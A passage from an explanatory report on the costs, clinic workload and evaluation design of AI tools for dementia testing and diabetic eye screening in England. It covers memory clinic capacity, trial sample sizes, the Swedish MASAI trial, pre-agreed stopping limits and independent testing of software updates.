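Something similar happened, without AI, when GP practices in south-west England tried online consultations, in which patients filled in a form instead of booking an appointment. Jones, Weatherly and colleagues (2025) report in *Unit Costs of Health and Social Care 2024 Manual* that 39% of a sample of 482 forms led to a face-to-face GP appointment and 39% to a phone call. Dealing with a form cost about £46 on average, compared with £45 for an ordinary ten-minute appointment.

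### From a positive memory test to a diagnosis

In the earlier example, a test with 85% sensitivity and specificity flagged 16,750 of 100,000 people over 65, of whom 2,125 had dementia. The follow-up might go like this:

1. Everyone flagged sees a GP for ten minutes, at £45. The GP looks for other explanations, such as depression or a medicine, and orders blood tests, which might cost £20 (a guess).
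2. The GP refers everyone to a memory clinic, and everyone goes.
3. The clinic's assessment costs £1,138 per person, the average that Jones and colleagues give. This includes brain scans for the patients who need them.
4. Each patient has two clinic appointments. The first lasts 86.5 minutes, the average in a 2015 survey of 73 English services by Chrysanthaki, Fernandes and colleagues (2017), in *Can Memory Assessment Services (MAS) in England be categorized?* The second, to discuss the results, lasts 40 minutes, a typical length for follow-up appointments in the same survey.

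| Step | People | Cost | Appointment time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP | 16,750 | £0.75 million | 2,800 hours |
| Blood tests | 16,750 | £0.34 million | Not counted |
| Memory clinic, including scans | 16,750 | £19.1 million | 35,300 hours |
| **Total for each person found to have dementia** | | **£9,480** | **18 hours, 17 of them at the clinic** |

The cost per case is high because the clinic assesses about eight people to find one with dementia. If 30% of the people assessed had dementia, as in Chambers and colleagues' example of a memory clinic, the same steps would cost about £4,000 per case.

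The £1,138 figure is the least certain. It comes from a study of 69 clinics at 2013–14 prices, adjusted for inflation. That study, *The cost of diagnosis and early support in patients with cognitive decline* (Pennington, Gomes and colleagues, 2016), found that clinics' costs ranged from £320 to £5,400 per new patient. A clinic might also clear a healthy person flagged by screening faster than a typical patient, which would lower the average.

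Many people would refuse an assessment. If 66% did, as in the CHOICE trial in Indiana, the clinics would be easier to staff because they would see about 5,700 people instead of 16,750. But they would find only about 720 people with dementia instead of 2,125, so the clinics' cost per case would stay the same.

The table leaves out support and follow-up in the six months after assessment, which cost another £1,214 per patient on average. Without them, a diagnosis would do little good. The table also leaves out monitoring for people who turn out to have mild cognitive impairment rather than dementia. If they made up a fifth of the 14,625 false positives, a yearly 40-minute review for each would take another 1,950 hours a year.

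The table also omits amyloid tests. Based on the rough proportions used earlier for drug treatment, about 640 of the 2,125 people with dementia would have mild Alzheimer's disease. They might need a special scan or a spinal fluid test before they could have an anti-amyloid drug. The NHS doesn't routinely pay for those drugs, so it would have little reason to test for amyloid at present.

The GP step is also difficult. Wilson and Jungner warned of confusion when a programme sends people with doubtful results to doctors who did not help set its rules. Some patients who need treatment may not get it, and others with borderline results may receive long-term treatment. A GP who receives a list of patients flagged by software would need clear instructions about whom to refer.

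### What memory clinics can absorb

The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Survey of Memory Assessment Services in England, Wales and Jersey 2025* (2026) has the latest national figures. The median service received 989 referrals in a year and had 134 people waiting for a first assessment. Services received about two more referrals a year for every 1,000 extra people in their area. At that rate, a typical service covers about half a million people, nearly 100,000 of them over 65, so the 16,750 people flagged in the example would all go to one clinic.

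The comparison looks worse against an older, lower baseline. The commentary *Heads in the sand may leave old age psychiatry looking foolish* reports that two services studied by Judy Rubinsztein and colleagues each received five referrals a year per 1,000 people over 64. At that rate, an area with 100,000 people in this age group would have 500 referrals a year.

Memory clinics are already slow. The median wait from referral to diagnosis was 137 days in 2025, up from 132 in 2023. NHS guidance proposes six weeks for most patients, but the National Audit of Dementia's *Spotlight Audit in Memory Assessment Services 2023* (2024) found that only 10% were diagnosed within that time in 2023. Average waits that year ranged from 44 days at one service to 347 at another.

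Clinics would need new posts and people trained to fill them. Filling existing vacancies would not help much, because 92% of services have vacancy rates of 10% or less. In the 2015 survey, services completed 6.4 first appointments a month for each full-time staff member, including administrators. At that rate, 16,750 assessments would occupy about 218 full-time staff for a year, or about five weeks of one person's work for each case of dementia found.

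People who already have symptoms would wait longer. Suppose a clinic receives 989 referrals a year and has just enough staff to assess them, and screening adds 20% more referrals but no staff. After a year, the queue would grow from 134 people to 332, and the wait for a first assessment would rise from about seven weeks to about 17. Screening fewer than 1,200 people would add that many referrals if everyone flagged accepted one. If two-thirds refused, it would take about 3,500 people.

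England has about 11 million people over 65. If one round of screening flagged the same share of them, assessing everyone flagged would cost about £2.1 billion. English memory services cost around £125 million in 2014, according to Chrysanthaki and colleagues. Even after allowing for inflation, the assessments would cost more than ten times that annual cost.

### Graders and hospitals in diabetic eye screening

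Graders have to check the photographs that the screening software flags, and hospital eye clinics have to see the patients the graders then refer.

With EyeArt as the first reader, second graders in London would check about 540 of every 1,000 visits, up from about 410. Across the 2.2 million people screened each year, that is about 286,000 more checks. Assuming each check takes two minutes, second graders would work 9,500 more hours, while primary graders would save 73,000. Total grading time would fall a great deal, but a service that dismissed its primary graders without training some of them as second graders would have too few second graders.

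The second graders would spend about nine minutes for each case of referable disease that EyeArt found. At £44 an hour, the rate Jones and colleagues give for a community health professional on NHS pay band 5, that would cost about £7. The hospital appointment is extra, but the graders would already have ruled out nearly all of the false positives. In dementia screening, the clinic has to rule them out itself.

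Hospital clinics would get more patients if graders upheld some of the software's false positives, or if the software found real disease that people now miss. About 1.9 million people screened each year don't have referable retinopathy. If the whole pathway's specificity fell by one percentage point, about 19,000 more of them would be sent for hospital care or closer monitoring. If the pathway found 98.2% of referable cases instead of 94.6%, it would also send on about 9,500 more people who need to be seen.

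These numbers are small compared with the 7.5 million outpatient appointments that NHS ophthalmology provides each year, but the specialty already makes up almost 10% of the NHS waiting list, according to Healthcare Management's *NHS provides eye scans closer to home for people with diabetes*. Macdonald and colleagues warn that even small losses of specificity could lengthen waits and delay treatment. Delay is more dangerous in ophthalmology than in most specialties because a patient whose macula is swelling can lose sight while waiting.

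The number of photographs to read can also fall while the number of eye examinations rises. In the Navarre study, which had no control group, ophthalmologists had 13% fewer photographs to read after GPs began using AI, but 50% more eye examinations to do.

English services can keep some of the extra patients out of hospital. Under *Diabetic eye screening cohort management*, people who need closer monitoring may stay in the screening programme's surveillance clinics. These clinics increasingly use optical coherence tomography, which shows swelling that can only be inferred from a photograph. The NHS expects to give these scans to 60,000 people and avoid up to 120,000 hospital appointments a year. If each of the 19,000 extra patients needed two hospital appointments, those appointments would offset about a third of that reduction.

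### Does AI free staff and clear backlogs?

Supporters of AI argue that it frees the capacity needed for follow-up. In Oman's programme, the most striking example, the reported wait for a specialist fell to eight days even though the software referred almost 30% of people to one. If the reported wait is right, shorter screening visits saved more specialist time than the referrals used.

England would gain less in this way. Its ophthalmologists don't do the first reading, so software would free up graders, who cannot treat patients in an eye clinic. However, graders could learn to run the surveillance scans, and the time saved on grading would then lead to fewer hospital visits. A health service would have to plan and pay for this retraining.

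Whether an AI test for dementia saves staff time depends on what it replaces. England does not screen people for dementia with paper tests, so an AI test would save no staff time there, and the positive results from testing 100,000 people would create 35,300 hours of work in memory clinics. If staff were already spending ten minutes giving each of those people a paper test, an AI test that needed no staff would save about 16,700 hours.

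AI might save time if GPs used it on patients who have already come to them with a memory problem. *The Use of a Computerized Cognitive Assessment to Improve the Efficiency* is a protocol for a study that would compare a computerised test with specialists' diagnoses and estimate how much time and money it could save as a filter before the memory clinic. The researchers planned to leave out patients with inconclusive results, which would make the filter look better than it is because those patients would still need a clinic appointment.

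### Where there is no next step

Wilson and Jungner thought follow-up was hardest in developing countries, where doctors were few and far apart. In the Tanzanian trial, same-day AI results doubled attendance, but nearly two-thirds of people with referable disease still did not reach the eye clinic in time.

Low attendance can hide a shortage of treatment. A programme that doubles attendance also doubles the number of its patients at the eye clinic, but the clinic has no more doctors or lasers than before. In a region without a hospital that can treat them, many people would learn that they might go blind but be unable to get treatment nearby. They could still try to control their blood sugar and blood pressure, but that is a poor substitute for laser treatment once new blood vessels have grown in the eye.

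A ministry can calculate how many people to screen from the number of new patients its hospitals can see. Suppose a hospital can see ten new patients a week, the software flags a quarter of the people screened, and 36% of those flagged attend. The programme can then screen about 110 people a week. If better counselling raised attendance to 72%, it could screen only about 55 until the hospital expanded.

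### Ways to limit the load

A stricter cut-off or a second test would reduce the number of people sent to memory clinics. The table uses the earlier test and the costs above. It assumes that a GP gives the second test in the ten-minute appointment, and that only people who fail it have blood tests.

| Version | Sent to clinic | Dementia cases found | Cost per case | Clinic hours per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
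| Original test | 16,750 | 2,125 | £9,480 | 17 |
| Stricter cut-off (95% specificity, 67% sensitivity) | 6,550 | 1,675 | £4,700 | 8 |
| Second test, independent errors | 4,000 | 1,806 | £2,980 | 5 |
| Second test that clears only half of the false positives | 9,120 | 1,806 | £6,260 | 11 |

The second test finds more cases than the stricter cut-off, but it sends fewer people to clinic only if its errors are largely independent of the first test's. Even the best version would give a typical clinic four years' worth of referrals.

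A programme could also invite people in stages, for example one age group at a time, which would spread the work out without reducing it. If a clinic could do 100 extra assessments a year, it would need 40 years to see the 4,000 people in the best version, or about 14 years if two-thirds refused. Many of those who tested negative at the start would have developed dementia long before the first round ended.

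Risk scores offer more control because staff can rank patients and contact only as many as the clinic can see. But the cut-off would then depend on the local queue. People with the same score might get an invitation in a town with a short wait but not in a town with a long one, which would be hard to defend in a national programme.

The most direct safeguard is for planners to agree a waiting-time limit before they invite anyone for screening. They could reserve a fixed number of appointments for people found by screening, and stop inviting more if people with symptoms wait longer than the limit. A natural limit is 18 weeks from referral to diagnosis, which London's memory services were asked to adopt from May 2025, according to NHS England's *Evaluation of an 18 week Referral to treatment pathway* (2026). The Royal College of Psychiatrists found that only 48% of services had an average wait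 of 18 weeks or less, so more than half could not begin screening under this rule.

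## What evidence should a pilot produce before it becomes a national programme?

A pilot of AI eye grading should show that the whole screening pathway still finds dangerous disease when it includes the software, and that graders and hospitals can handle the resulting work. Dementia has no established screening programme, so a dementia pilot must also show that people who are screened have better outcomes than people who are not. England has run neither kind of pilot.

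### Three kinds of study

For the UK NSC, Macdonald and colleagues described three studies that together could justify adding software to diabetic eye screening. Each would be safe to begin once the previous one had gone well.

The cheapest evidence comes from retrospective studies, in which researchers run the software on photographs that a programme already holds and compare its results with the recorded grades. This puts no patient at risk and lets researchers test several products on the same photographs. The software must not have been trained on these photographs, because a model can learn the quirks of its training images and then do badly on new ones. The researchers should include everyone screened over a set period and compare the software with graders' ordinary work, since people may grade differently when they know they are in a study. A set of photographs with extra cases of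 rare disease helps to test sensitivity, but it cannot give a realistic estimate of specificity or cost.

A retrospective study cannot show how the next grader in the screening process reacts to the software, and its photographs become outdated. The North East London images date from 2021 and 2022. In October 2023, England began inviting people every two years instead of every year once they had two clear results in a row, so the people who attend today are, as a group, at somewhat higher risk than those in the images.

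The next study is prospective but silent. The software reads each new photograph alongside the human graders, but nobody acts on its results. This can reveal crashes, faulty connections to the booking system, and worse performance in a clinic than on a research server. A new screening centre could also use a silent run as a local check before acting on the software's results. A silent run cannot measure how the software affects patients or staff, because its results do not change anyone's care or work.

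In the last of the three studies, staff act on the software's results. Only this study can measure the final grades, the second graders' behaviour and the number of people sent to hospital. It comes last because it exposes patients to the software's mistakes. Macdonald and colleagues recommend designing it so that it can grow directly into a national rollout if the results are good. That would save years but make the rollout harder to stop.

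### Where England's evaluation stands

Reviewers for the UK National Screening Committee concluded in March 2026 that the evidence was good enough for an in-service evaluation, a planned test inside the live programme. They would admit only products that match human graders' sensitivity, show no bias by age or ethnic group and have regulatory approval. On the London figures, EyeArt, EyeCheckup AI and NEC would meet the first two conditions.

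The reviewers want the evaluation to measure the accuracy of the full pathway, the next grader's behaviour, workload, reporting times, staff training, and referrals for examination and for treatment. It should also show whether the software connects to existing IT, whether patients and clinicians accept it, and whether it saves money without worse results. The reviewers want results from each centre separately because the best accuracy evidence comes from a single screening centre.

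The consultation on this advice closed on 3 August 2026, and no recommendation has followed so far. The UK National Screening Committee's *Minutes published of UK NSC June 2026 meeting* (2026) did not cover AI grading, and by early December the committee had announced nothing further about it on its blog (UK National Screening Committee, 2026). The November minutes should appear in early January 2027, and the committee next meets on 18 March.

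The UK National Screening Committee already uses in-service evaluations for newborn screening. Scotland began one for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, on 23 March 2026, for an initial two years. The committee says another, for a severe immune deficiency, is continuing beyond its original plan, partly to collect five years of follow-up on children with positive results. Rare diseases need long evaluations, but an evaluation of eye screening would collect cases much faster, so there would be less reason to extend it without a decision.

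### Four ways to make the comparison

In a paired study, human graders and software read the same photographs, so differences between patients cannot distort the comparison. The study also needs far fewer patients than one that uses separate groups. This design suits the silent stage well, when the software's results do not affect care. It is less useful once staff act on the results, because each patient can receive only one kind of care and nobody can observe what would have happened under the other.

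A before-and-after study compares a service's results in the year before the software arrived with those in the year after. It is cheap, but it cannot separate the software's effect from the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime. Suppose 120 of every 1,000 people screened have referable disease, and 500 others are at such low risk that none of them has it. If those 500 start coming every two years instead of every year, the service sees 750 people a year and the share with referable disease rises from 12% to 16%. Someone comparing only those percentages could wrongly conclude that the software was finding more disease.

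A stepped rollout, which researchers call a stepped-wedge trial, handles this better. Suppose 12 local services start with human grading, and every three months two of them, chosen at random, switch to the software, so that all 12 have it after 18 months. Between the first switch and the last, some services use the software and others don't, so a nationwide change would affect both groups. Managers tend to like the design because every service eventually gets the software, but that is a drawback if the software turns out to be worse.

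Missed disease also takes time to come to light. Someone wrongly cleared may not return for two years, by which time every service may have switched pathways. Researchers would have to attribute each missed case to the pathway in use when the photograph was taken, and keep collecting data for two years after the last switch.

The strongest design is a randomised trial. The programme's computer could send each person's photographs at random either to the software or to a primary grader, so the two groups would differ only by chance. But the same second graders would read photographs from both groups, and habits they picked up from the software's flags could affect how they read the photographs sent to primary graders. Randomising whole services avoids this problem but requires a larger trial, because people in one service tend to get similar results. If each service supplied 100 people with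 proliferative retinopathy, and only 1% of the variation in missed cases came from differences between services, the trial would need about twice as many people.

### How MASAI tested AI inside a programme

MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial, is the best model for testing AI inside a working programme. It enrolled women who came for routine screening in 2021 and 2022. AI cut readings by 44%, because most mammograms went to one radiologist instead of two.

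The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. These include cancers that screening missed and that later caused symptoms. This was a better choice than the number of cancers found at screening, which rises if the software detects harmless disease.

Before the trial, the researchers decided that AI-supported reading would pass if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. After two years, Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. AI therefore passed, but narrowly, and even with almost 106,000 women the trial did not establish whether AI reduces interval cancers.

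The researchers also planned a safety check partway through, which AI-supported reading would pass if it found more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women. It found 6.1, against 5.1 with standard reading. The limit was lenient, because AI-supported reading could have found two-fifths fewer cancers than standard reading and still passed, but they had at least set it in advance.

The MASAI trial used one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists in one part of Sweden, and it did not measure deaths. Britain is now running its own trial, which uses AI as the second reader of mammograms and will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to BriefTea's *Cambridge trials AI as second reader for NHS breast screening*.

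### The equivalent of an interval cancer

For eyes, the equivalent is proliferative retinopathy, or other disease needing prompt treatment, that doctors find after a clear screening result and no later than the next routine appointment. Some patients would go to hospital with a bleed in the eye, but the next set of photographs would reveal most cases. Independent graders could then check the earlier photographs for visible damage, without knowing whether a person or the AI had cleared them, to separate missed disease from disease that developed later.

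For dementia, the nearest equivalent is a diagnosis within a year or two of a negative test, which is a much weaker measure. In the earlier example of 100,000 people over 65, 83,250 tested negative, including 375 who had dementia. Doctors might diagnose a quarter of the 375, or about 94 people, within a year. If 1% of the people who tested negative developed dementia during the same year, there would be about 830 new cases, and some of those would be diagnosed too. Researchers could learn little about the test from this count. They would have to give a full assessment to a random sample of people with negative results.

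Unlike MASAI, a dementia trial would also need an unscreened group, and its main outcome would have to be how people and their families fare.

### A trial of 65,000 people in each group

Missed proliferative retinopathy is rare enough to make even a simple trial large. Suppose 1% of people screened have it, about the share in London, and the human pathway misses 3.6% of them. That is 36 missed cases per 100,000 people. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, to 7.2%, while accepting the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of cases needed in each group is:

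$$m = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates, 0.036 and 0.072, and 7.85 is the constant for 80% power and a 5% significance level. The formula gives 615 cases per group. Since only one person in 100 is a case, each group needs 61,500 people, or about 65,000 if one in 20 has no usable final grade. The trial's result would depend on roughly 22 missed cases in one group and 44 in the other.

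Detecting a 50% rise instead of a doubling would take far more people, about 220,000 in each group. To detect a doubling, a paired study needs about 62,000 people in total, roughly half as many as a randomised trial. It needs even fewer if human graders and software tend to miss the same difficult photographs.

Counting all referable disease makes the trial much easier. At London's rates, with 12% of people affected and 5.4% of cases missed, about 3,300 people in each group would be enough to detect a doubling of the miss rate. But each group would contain only about 33 people with proliferative disease, and the human pathway would miss one of them. A pilot of that size could produce reassuring results overall but provide almost no evidence about the patients most likely to go blind.

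In any of these designs, researchers have to find the missed cases. Independent graders could reread everyone's photographs, which would take about 4,300 hours for 130,000 people at two minutes each. Otherwise, the researchers have to wait for the next appointment, when the missed cases may be found.

### Must a pilot measure sight loss?

Macdonald and colleagues report that the UK NSC and NICE agree that policy should be based on patients' outcomes, not test accuracy alone. They add that the evidence need not come from a single study. In an approach called linked evidence, separate studies measure how much disease the new test finds, how that disease progresses and how well treatment works, and a model combines their results.

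Few steps link a missed case of eye disease to vision loss. If software doubled the missed cases in the example, 36 more people per 100,000 would go home with untreated proliferative retinopathy. In the old laser trial, treatment lowered the risk of severe vision loss within two years by about 10 percentage points. Counting one eye per person, the extra misses would cause about four more cases of severe vision loss per 100,000 people screened (36 × 10%). This estimate may be too high, because the cases software misses could be milder than those in the trial.

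No British trial could directly detect a difference that small, because it would need about eight million people in each group and the UK has about 4.5 million adults with diabetes.

People who want outcomes measured reply that linked evidence has misled screening before. An early sign of success, such as finding more cancers at an early stage, does not guarantee fewer deaths. The UK National Screening Committee's *Experts discuss the challenges of using surrogate endpoints in cancer screening* (2025) reports that experts at a webinar thought surrogate outcomes could speed up the adoption of cancer screening but needed careful validation. The *UK National Screening Committee position statement on surrogate outcomes* also lists harms, equity, acceptability, feasibility and cost among the factors the committee must weigh, and a model of missed disease covers few of them.

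Linked evidence seems good enough for England's proposal, because the referral threshold would stay the same and the laser trials would still apply. Those trials would not cover a programme that also referred people with milder damage.

In the CHOICE trial, most people who screened positive for dementia refused an assessment, and nobody has shown that treatment or support helps people whose dementia is found by screening. A pilot that reported only how many people it diagnosed would not answer the main question, which is whether screening helps them.

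Judging by the Indiana results, a trial that measured quality of life across everyone invited would need more than 200,000 people in each group. A smaller trial could use two tests and randomly assign only those who fail both to an offer of immediate assessment and support or to usual care. With the two independent tests described earlier, 45% of these people would have dementia. If a third accepted the offer and those with dementia gained as much as in the earlier calculation, about 2,800 people in each group would be enough, but about 140,000 would have to take the first test to find them.

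The ethical objection is that half of the people who failed both tests would not get the offer. Researchers could tell participants this before they agreed to take part, and anyone worried could still see a GP. Withholding the offer is easier to defend while nobody knows whether the offer does any good.

### Should a country with no screening accept less?

A health ministry whose patients get no eye examinations has a reasonable argument for a lower standard. Software that detects 85% of referable disease would fall short of London's graders, but it is better than finding disease only when people lose their sight. Some people would also lose their vision while the ministry waited years for better evidence.

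The counterargument is that a missed case may do more harm in a country with no recall system. An English patient whom the software wrongly clears will be tested again within two years, and other graders may catch the disease then. Without recall, the wrong result may be the only one a patient ever gets, and it could persuade them to ignore later symptoms. Spending on cameras and licences may also reduce the budget for treatment lasers.

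On balance, such a country can accept less accuracy than England, but it needs more evidence about treatment. Its pilot should count how many people are treated for every 1,000 screened. The trial that LSHTM helped run in Tanzania shows that randomised research is feasible in these settings, and a rollout can include it cheaply. A ministry cannot start in every district at once, so it could choose the order at random and compare the districts that have begun with those still waiting. The pilot should also check accuracy locally, because products ranked differently in London and Kilimanjaro.

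This argument does not apply to dementia. No country has an established dementia screening programme of proven benefit, so a lower standard for places without screening would apply everywhere.

### Limits agreed before the start

A pilot should start with written limits for pausing, stopping and expanding, because everyone involved will later have staff, contracts and reputations invested in it. For eye screening, the most important limit is on the number of cases of proliferative retinopathy the software clears. Reviewers for the UK National Screening Committee suggested that people should at first check more than the usual 10% of cleared photographs, and the arithmetic supports this.

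EyeArt cleared 52% of visits in London and missed 0.6% of proliferative cases. In 100,000 visits, it would clear 52,000 and wrongly send home about six people with proliferative disease. Suppose a new camera or a faulty connection pushed its misses up to 4%, or 40 people:

| Share of cleared visits checked | Visits checked | Missed cases found, normal performance | Missed cases found, faulty performance |
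|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,200 | 0.6 | 4 |
| 50% | 26,000 | 3 | 20 |

With 10% checks, chance could hide a fault, because checkers would find at most one missed case about one time in 11 even if the software was faulty. With 50% checks, a rule to pause at eight missed cases would almost always catch the fault, and would wrongly pause a good system only about one time in 80. The additional checks would take around 700 hours, a small amount of work for the first year.

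Other limits should cover later stages of screening, such as the backlog of cases awaiting a second grader and the wait at the eye or memory clinic. The conditions for expanding the pilot need to be just as definite. A sensible one, borrowed from MASAI, is that the confidence interval for missed disease must exclude an agreed increase. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a small pilot will nearly always produce that result.

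Averages can hide a failure in one group, so the reviewers asked for results by age, sex and ethnicity. Even a large trial has limited power to detect such failures. If 17% of patients were Black, as in London, a group of 65,000 would include about 11,000 Black patients, of whom 110 would have proliferative disease. The human pathway would miss about four of them and a pathway twice as bad would miss about eight, a difference that chance could easily explain. For subgroups, researchers will have to use all referable disease, which would give about 1,300 cases. Testing each of the 20 combinations of four ethnic categories and five age bands at the usual 5% level would also carry a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

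A pilot should also record who stops attending. Macdonald and colleagues want researchers to compare uptake and trust between groups. If distrust of software kept away 1% of current attenders, and they had disease at the same rate as everyone else, the programme would miss 10 proliferative cases per 100,000 people, more than the six that EyeArt would miss.

### Software updates and independent testing

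Manufacturers update most of these systems regularly, so the existing evidence covers different versions. In its 2021 review, the UK NSC judged EyeArt version 2.1 safe and cost-effective, but the London study measured the accuracy of version 3.0.0. Nobody has calculated the cost-effectiveness of the newer version for the UK.

The obvious safeguard is a bank of graded photographs that manufacturers never see. Each new version would be tested on the whole bank before it went live, and graders would review every case that the old and new versions graded differently. The London collection includes 1,978 visits with proliferative disease. If an update lowered EyeArt's sensitivity for it from 99.4% to 98.4%, the number missed would rise from about 12 to 32, which would be hard to overlook. A short silent run in a few clinics could then check that the update worked with current cameras and IT. The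 bank would need fresh photographs every year or so. Manufacturers should not get detailed results from it, because they could gradually tune their software to pass.

Regulators may take on part of this work. The UK government has accepted all 44 recommendations of a doctor-led commission on regulating AI in healthcare, according to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026). A screening programme can act sooner by requiring in its contracts that it approve each update before use.

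Whoever runs the bank should be independent of the companies. Companies' own studies tend to give better results, and Macdonald and colleagues explain that a company may leave out poor photographs or choose a dataset because it is quick and cheap to obtain. The London team built a platform on which researchers run every product themselves, and it could also be used for retesting. Digital Health's *AI testing platform removes commercial bias for NHS use* (2025) describes diabetic eye disease as the platform's first example.

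Researchers who are independent of manufacturers can still favour the technology. In Digital Health's *The case for scaling AI in screening for disease*, the leader of the London study argues for wider use and writes that AI can detect sight-threatening disease with 96–99% accuracy. This figure is close to the eight systems' sensitivity for proliferative retinopathy, but some systems were much less sensitive to referable disease as a whole, and the figure does not account for false positives. The researchers who evaluate a pilot should therefore publish their limits and analysis plan before it starts, and a separate group should decide whether those limits have been crossed.
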